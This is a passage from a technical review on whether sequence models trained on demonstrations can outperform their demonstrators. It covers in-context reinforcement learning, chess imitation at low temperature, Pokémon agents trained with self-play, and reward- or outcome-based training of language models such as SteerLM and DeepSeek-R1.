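Ma and colleagues' version of Algorithm Distillation replaces older history with a short learned summary, which lets the model use a longer past without more computation. It beat ordinary Algorithm Distillation on Key-to-Door, but Ma and colleagues say that the poor performance of the source algorithm, PPO, limited both versions.

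One way to surpass the demonstrator is to change the training histories. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) replaces the learning algorithm with a fixed policy plus random noise that shrinks over time, so the histories look like learning. When the fixed policy was mediocre, the in-context agent outperformed it, which is evidence from simple environments that such an agent can beat its best single demonstrator. The model may do this by continuing the upward trend beyond the end of the recorded histories.

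Another way is to plan. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trained the transformer to predict the next observation, the reward and the return-to-go as well as the action. At run time it plans by beam search, as the Trajectory Transformer does. How the environment responds to an action doesn't depend on how slowly the source algorithm learned, so these predictions don't inherit its slowness. Son and colleagues report higher scores than earlier in-context methods on grid tasks and simulated robot arms, using far fewer environment steps. These comparisons are stronger evidence of faster learning than of surpassing the source's final performance.

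### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the network imitates. Each training example of their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has three parts:

- a set of recorded interactions from one task, which any policy may have collected, even a random one
- a state from the same task
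- the optimal action in that state, which is the label to predict

This objective has no exploration term, yet the trained model explores. Suppose that, given a few recorded trips, the ferry has a 70% chance of being the best crossing and the tunnel has a 30% chance. In training examples with records like these, the label was "ferry" 70% of the time, so the network learns to output those probabilities. Sampling an action from them amounts to drawing one guess about the task from current beliefs and acting on it. Statisticians call this *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling in bandit problems. This method tries options that might be best and drops them once the evidence is against them.

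Lee and colleagues proved that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same behaviour under three conditions. The network must fit its training distribution exactly. Whoever collected the interactions must have acted only on what they had observed. In tasks with several steps, the model must see its earlier states and actions in the current episode. The version Lee and colleagues tested omits this history.

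DPT lost far less reward on *linear bandits* than the algorithm that collected its training data. In these problems, each arm's average reward depends on a few hidden features that the arms share. The data came from a Thompson sampler that treated every arm separately, but DPT learned to use the shared structure. It came close to LinUCB, which is given the features in advance.

Theory also suggests that DPT is ahead. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound over $K$ pulls is $d\sqrt{K}$ for DPT with $d$ features and $\sqrt{|A|K}$ for the sampler with $|A|$ arms. With 10 features and 1,000 arms, that is $10\sqrt{K}$ against about $32\sqrt{K}$. Both are upper bounds, so the experiment is better evidence.

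In a 10 by 10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave DPT interactions from random play that earned 1.1 points on average. On 20 goals unseen in training, the model earned 61.5. If the random play had reached the goal even once, the model went straight there. The Algorithm Distillation model did worse with the same random data, because it was trained to improve on the behaviour in its context, not to jump to the best. DPT also stitched demonstrations together. After training on expert demonstrations of two tasks, it found a path for a third with only demonstrations of the first two in its context.

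### Who is the demonstrator?

The optimal-action labels complicate these results, because the Thompson sampler collected the interactions but the labels came from an expert who knew which arm was best. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) formally separates the algorithm that collects the data from the expert that labels the actions. DPT surpasses the algorithm and imitates the expert. Its achievement is doing this on new tasks, where it has no labels. Ma and colleagues' main reservation about DPT's higher score on Key-to-Door is that optimal actions are generally unavailable in ordinary tasks.

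Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer test with no outside expert. They trained PPO agents for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 Dark Room tasks, then trained DPT on interactions from the agents' training records, with the trained agents' choices as labels. This version did about as well as the one trained on optimal labels and beat Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data. PPO learning from scratch had made no significant progress after 40 episodes on a new task. These results support the claim that DPT learns faster than PPO, but they don't show that it reached higher returns than the trained PPO agents whose choices it copied.

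### Testing the link to posterior sampling

The equivalence proof assumes a perfect fit, which no real network achieves. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

First, in a simple bandit, a rational observer's beliefs should depend only on the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. The researchers sorted each record by reward, or replaced an arm's rewards with different ones that had the same total, and checked whether the model's action probabilities changed.

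The second is that beliefs don't drift predictably. If a model gives the ferry a 70% chance of being best, that figure should still average 70% after the model simulates further trips using its own predictions. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen, Du and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. One, GDPT, learns to predict the next action and reward in an expert's record, which makes it resemble Algorithm Distillation.

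The tests covered three kinds of bandit, with 5,000 samples each. All three models failed every test of the first property. The two variants also failed the tests of the second, except in two of GDPT's settings. A network built to ignore the order of the record passed the sorting test automatically but failed the others.

With 5,000 samples, even a small deviation gives a tiny p-value, so these results show that the deviations are systematic, but not that they are large. On one type of bandit, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's even though GDPT failed the tests. The failures matter mostly for the theory, because DPT's regret guarantees assume an equivalence that trained networks don't satisfy. The evidence that DPT beats its data source therefore comes from the experiments.

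### A learning rule inside one attention layer

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that a single layer of *linear attention*, a simplified form of the transformer's core operation, can carry out one step of two classical algorithms exactly. One is SARSA, which estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of features, $w^\top \phi$, and corrects the weights $w$ after each batch of $n$ steps:

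$$w' = w + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_i \delta_i\, \phi_i, \qquad \delta_i = r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top \phi_{i+1} - w^\top \phi_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gap between the value predicted at step $i$ and the value implied by the next step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The layer's input has one column for each recorded step, containing that step's features, the next step's features and the reward. A last column contains the current weights. Attention multiplies the last column with each of the others, and with the right parameters each product is exactly $\delta_i$. The layer then adds up the features $\phi_i$ in proportion to those products to get the correction to the weights. A program outside the network uses the new weights to choose actions and collect the next batch.

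Liang and Lai also proved that training a layer to copy these updates converges to the right parameters if it starts close enough to them. In experiments with 5,000 small random tasks, the trained layer found the predicted parameters. On 100 new random tasks, it improved at almost the same rate as the algorithm it had copied and fell short of the best possible policy by the same margin.

They attribute that margin to the simple value function. But the SARSA experiments used 36 random features for 36 state-action pairs, which is enough to represent any values, so slow learning or random exploration is a more likely cause. Either way, the layer copies its source faithfully and doesn't surpass it. The proof covers only linear attention, and in the experiments a single head of ordinary softmax attention fell short of the source.

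### Tasks unlike those in training

Copying a general learning rule can help with unfamiliar tasks, because the rule doesn't depend on the task. Liang and Lai's frozen layer, trained only on random tasks, solved a grid with a cliff, finding the shortest safe path and matching SARSA's score to two decimals. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit, the odd-numbered arms usually paid in training and the even-numbered arms usually paid in the test. The Algorithm Distillation model still did nearly as well as UCB, while the expert-only model and RL² did badly. Neither Liang and Lai's layer nor the Algorithm Distillation model outperformed its source algorithm on these unfamiliar tasks.

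The model has to see enough tasks to learn a rule instead of a set of answers. In Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks, models trained on 18 or fewer showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Models trained on 37 to 151 showed a little, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

The broadest test is *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and building heating. The interactions came from demonstrators with added noise, and the labels were the demonstrators' own actions, so the demonstrator's score is the natural ceiling. On 46 new tasks, with demonstrations in the context, the model scored 102%, 100%, 92% and 78% of the demonstrator's level in its four best domains, and lower in the others. Starting with no demonstrations, it did about as well in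 eight of the ten domains. It can't transfer to an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks needs its own input and output layers.

Tasks that change midway are harder still. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that learning histories from unchanging tasks show clean improvement, but a model trained on them may not learn to notice when its earlier experience no longer applies.

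Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, put such changes into the training data. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on the FrozenLake grid world and changed the map every 20 to 40 episodes. They also shuffled the episodes, so the data showed no learning progress, and trained the model to predict values by bootstrapping instead of copying actions. On new maps, the model's score rose by about 900% as it played, so in-context learning does not require training on learning histories. However, the 900% is measured against the model's own early episodes, not against the algorithm that generated the data. The model also explored poorly, so for the first twenty episodes on each map a program replaced some of its moves with random ones.

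## Have sequence models surpassed the people whose records they learned from?

Most of the demonstrators in the experiments so far were programs. Sequence models have surpassed the people whose records they learned from in two games, though not by conditioning on a high return. A chess model beat the weak players it imitated by averaging out their mistakes. Pokémon agents that started from human battles reached the top of one human ranking, mostly by training on millions of battles against each other. In language models, quality labels steer the output towards the better part of the training data. Training on checked outcomes doesn't require good examples to imitate.

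### Chess: averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. Depending on the model, the players in those games were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. On this kind of scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% of the points. Each game is a line of text that lists the moves and then the result. The model reads from left to right, so the result comes too late to influence the moves, and nothing in the input acts as a target return. The input also contains neither board positions nor the rules of chess.

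The gain comes from a run-time setting, the *sampling temperature* $\tau$. The program raises each option's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely option.

Suppose three players often face the same position, which has one good move and three tempting blunders.

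| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| First blunder | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Second blunder | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Third blunder | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

An imitator learns the move probabilities in the last column. Each player prefers a different blunder to the good move, so the good move is the most common overall. At a temperature of 1, the imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, as each player does. At 0.5 it plays the good move 57% of the time, and near 0 it always does.

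The vote goes wrong if the players share a mistake. If all three preferred the same blunder, its average probability would be 60%, and a low temperature would make the model play it every time. Similarly, the courier riders took the road on three trips out of four, so a low-temperature clone always takes it and averages 5 points, one less than the riders.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can't beat the best expert without some such sharpening, at least when every expert is equally likely to supply the move in any position. With $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$, unlimited data leads the model to their average:

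$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the position and $y$ the move. The expected reward of $\bar f$ is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best one.

They also prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert in two cases. In the first, a single expert plays the best move but sometimes picks one at random. In the second, each expert is perfect in some positions and random in the others. For example, if one expert specialises in openings and the other in endgames, then in an endgame position with ten legal moves, the average of their play gives the best move 55% and every other move 5%. A low-temperature model therefore plays both phases perfectly, although each specialist plays one of them at random.

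At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere reports about 1450 for the first. A player rated 1450 would score about 93% against one rated 1000. Both models therefore exceed the second yardstick, the best single demonstrator. The third yardstick has little meaning here, because a win is the highest possible return and the record contains many wins.

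The ratings are indirect because the models did not play against people. They played 300 games against weak settings of the chess engine Stockfish, and Zhang and colleagues had rated those settings by playing them against networks that imitate human players.

The lower temperature helped mainly in a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model's move matched the engine's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

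The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the data lacked diversity. In common positions, the recorded moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. However, the other two models also stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a network of this size playing without a board.

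Plain clones beat the noisy simulated robots of the D4RL medium datasets for a similar reason. Averaging removes errors without adding knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A low temperature exaggerates whatever was common, whereas guidance exaggerates what made the good actions different.

### Pokémon: human battles, then self-play

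In a competitive Pokémon battle, both players simultaneously choose whether to use a move with the Pokémon on the field or switch to another one. Chance affects many outcomes, and each player sees only part of the opponent's team. People play on a website called Pokémon Showdown, which ranks players on a separate ladder for each set of rules. The site also estimates each player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, known as GXE. The best players have a GXE between 74% and 90%.

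In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) turned the site's archive of battles into training data. The archive shows only what a spectator saw, so their program replays each battle, infers the hidden parts of both teams from usage statistics, and reconstructs what each player could see. About 475,000 battles gave 950,000 episodes, one for each player in each battle.

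Their transformers read the battle so far and choose among nine actions, without a target return. The reward, which is mostly for winning, enters through a value function trained by bootstrapping. The loss for each step is

$$-w \log \pi(a \mid h) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(h, a')\right]$$

where $h$ is the battle so far. With $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, this is behaviour cloning. The reinforcement learning versions set $w$ by the advantage, for instance to 1 for actions with a positive advantage and 0 for the rest. Some also use the second term, which works as it does in QT.

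The largest reinforcement learning model trained only on human battles had a GXE of between 41% and 58% across the rule sets of the game's first four generations. This places it near the middle of the ladder, roughly level with the average demonstrator and far below the best. The comparison is approximate because the model played against people in early 2025, while the archive of human battles goes back to 2014.

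Against other agents, the reinforcement learning models clearly beat clones trained on the same battles, but faulty labels explain part of the gap. A spectator sometimes can't tell what a player chose, for example when the Pokémon was asleep, so Grigsby and colleagues filled in the missing choices with a small imitation model's guesses. Better guesses made no difference to the reinforcement learning agents, but they improved a small clone enough to overtake one 13 times its size, though it still ranked below the reinforcement learning agents. The value function had probably been screening out the bad labels, which helps but isn't the same as finding better moves than people do.

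Later results from the same project show how much each kind of data added. The scores below are computed from the agent-only rankings on UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon* page, where the University of Texas lab publishes its agents. Each score is an agent's estimated chance of beating a random agent from the lab's pool, averaged over four generations of the game and two collections of teams.

| Agent | Parameters | Training episodes | Score |
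|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with better labels | 15 million | 1 million human | 34.5 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 200 million | 1 million human | 36.5 |
| SyntheticRL-V1 | 200 million | 1 million human, 2 million agent | 44.3 |
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 200 million | 1 million human, 4 million agent | 55.6 |
| Kakuna | 142 million | 4 million human, 18 million agent | 67.4 |

When trained only on human battles, the reinforcement learning agent scored two points higher than a much smaller behaviour-cloning model. Adding battles between agents to the training data raised the score by about 30 more points, although the later agents also differ in other ways, such as how they learn values. UT-Austin-RPL credits almost all of the project's improvement to large and varied sets of battles between agents.

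The extra data also helped against people. SyntheticRL-V2 had a GXE between 64% and 80%, which Grigsby and colleagues estimate puts it in the top tenth of active players in each generation. It briefly ranked 31st in the world in the first generation.

The variety of the agents' battles mattered as much as their number. When SyntheticRL-V1 trained on battles against recent versions of itself with realistic teams, it became much better at beating itself but improved only inconsistently against people. It had started to play as if every opponent were a copy of itself. Grigsby and colleagues then used deliberately unusual teams and a wider mix of opponents, so that real battles wouldn't resemble the artificial ones.

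Gains against agents still don't carry over fully to people. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kakuna's GXE against people is 82% in the first generation, five points above SyntheticRL-V2. In the third and fourth generations it is 63% and 64%, slightly below the older agent. The paper calls its strongest agents competitive with top human players but "less than superhuman".

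The two winners of their 2025 competition used human records differently. In the first-generation contest, the winning team began with human battles and retrained over six rounds of battles between models, cutting the human share of the data from 100% to 10% to keep out poor decisions. Foul Play, which won under the ninth generation's rules, searches ahead in a simulator instead of imitating players, and uses human data only to guess the opponent's hidden team. Its GXE against people was above 80%, compared with Kakuna's 71% under the same rules.

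By 2026, learned agents had gone further in the first generation. According to UT-Austin-RPL, an ensemble based on Kakuna, and later one based on its successor Tauros, held first place on the human ladder. No active account has a higher rating than the one in first place, so by this measure the ensembles passed the best single demonstrator. The measure is noisy, since the site's rankings fluctuate and top players often use several accounts. The best single Tauros model has a GXE of 83%, which is within the range of the very best players. There is therefore strong evidence that these agents are better than almost everyone whose battles they learned from, but weaker evidence that they are better than all of them.

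In the official doubles format, where each side has two Pokémon on the field, a learned policy isn't enough without search. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) first cloned human replays, then improved through self-play, searching ahead before each decision and training its networks on the search results. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people and entered the top 500 at its peak. Without the search, its policy network lost even to a simple program that looks a few moves ahead. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained and compared cloned and reinforcement learning agents for the same format, and Yu reports that strong human players beat its agent after adapting to it over a few games.

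### Language models with quality labels

A language model's demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text. Reward conditioning is easy to apply to such a model, because a reward label can go in front of the text as an extra token.

*Quark* (2022) applies the act, relabel and retrain loop to language models. It adds $K$ new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each level of reward, and puts one before every prompt. The model writes continuations, a scoring program sorts them into $K$ equal groups by reward, and the model is trained to associate each token with its group. At run time the user supplies the top token. With five groups, a fifth of the data always carries the top label, so the user never asks for a level that has no examples, and the standard for that label rises as the model improves. The test tasks included making a model less toxic and less negative.

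*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applies labels much earlier, while the model is first learning from raw text. A program scores each sentence or line, and the method puts a "good" token before segments that score above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. At run time the model continues from the "good" token. The paper compares this with filtering, which discards the segments below the threshold and is the equivalent of filtered behaviour cloning. Adding the labels only when fine-tuning an existing model caused a notable drop in both capability and desired behaviour over the first 100 million tokens.

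SteerLM, a 2023 method, uses several labels at once. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes it, the method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how people would rate a response, from 0 to 4, on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and toxicity.
2. Use its predictions to annotate a large collection of responses.
3. Fine-tune the language model to produce each response, given the prompt and its ratings written out as text.

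At run time, the prompt specifies the best ratings, such as helpfulness 4 and toxicity 0. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using nine ratings. RECAP applies the same principle to robots, using written advantage labels.

The first version of SteerLM had a familiar weakness, which is that nothing in its training made the responses match the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version that addresses this. It trains the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ with ratings $a$:

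$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

The model samples several responses, and training shifts it towards those that the rating model scores as fitting the request. This reweights the model's outputs in the same way as return conditioning, so training can't produce a response that the original model would never write.

Labels like these can lift a model above the average of its training text, but they can't ask for anything better than the best of that text. The scale ends at the top label, and a harmless sentence already has the best possible toxicity score. Asking for the top label can also move a model away from ordinary language. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the researchers' own implementation of SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned model it started from, and its perplexity (how unlikely its text is under a reference model) became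 very large. Their method, which uses written feedback instead of numbers, stayed close to the starting model.

### A reward recovered from the demonstrations

Labels aren't the only way to get more out of demonstrations. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derive a reward from imitation itself. They fine-tune a model on 100,000 demonstrations and save a copy halfway through. The reward for writing a token $a$ after text $s$ is how much more likely the finished model is to write it than the half-trained one:

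$$\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

Here SFT stands for *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behaviour cloning for language models, and "ref" marks the half-trained copy. In an arithmetic example that multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the finished model on this reward.

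This resembles guidance. If a penalty of weight $\lambda$ keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model, the best policy over whole responses is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

so it continues in the direction in which fine-tuning was already moving. The trained models consistently beat the fine-tuned ones on four tests of following instructions.

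Their guarantee is weaker than their experimental results. It subtracts $2H$ times the largest error in the reward from the measured gain, where $H$ is the length of the response. For a response of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, it subtracts up to 10 points of reward. Language models wrote many of the demonstrations, and the main comparison is with the fine-tuned model. The results therefore show an improvement over imitation, but they don't show that the model surpasses the people or programs it imitated.

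### Training on checked outcomes

DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained with rewards based on checks of its finished answers. Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a model trained on ordinary text and skipped supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover R1), its rewards came only from fixed rules that checked, for example, whether the answer matched the known one, whether the code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format.

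The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, much as Luo and Zhu's method compares continuations. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn 1 point each while the rest earn 0. The group's average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model receives no target or quality label, and no person has to demonstrate the reasoning that leads to the answer.

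R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer process for the full model, in four stages:

1. Fine-tune on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Train by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards.
3. Let the model write many answers, keep the best, and fine-tune on those together with data for other tasks, about 800,000 examples in all.
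4. Train by reinforcement learning again on tasks of every kind, with a learned model of people's preferences supplying some of the rewards.

The third stage is filtered behaviour cloning on the model's own episodes. Outcome training can therefore still include copying good episodes, but these now come from a policy that has already improved, so the best of them can be better than any of the human examples.

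Reinforcement learning also depends on imitation, because it can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds, and the model's ability to find any comes from text that people wrote. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each one's reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that question. Offline methods face the same obstacle when rewards are all-or-nothing, but here the model can keep trying.

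How far a model can surpass its human sources depends partly on how its answers are checked. Matching against a known answer works only for questions that somebody has already answered, although the model may find a better route to the answer than any person recorded. Running code against tests is less restrictive, because a correct solution can pass even if nobody has written it before.
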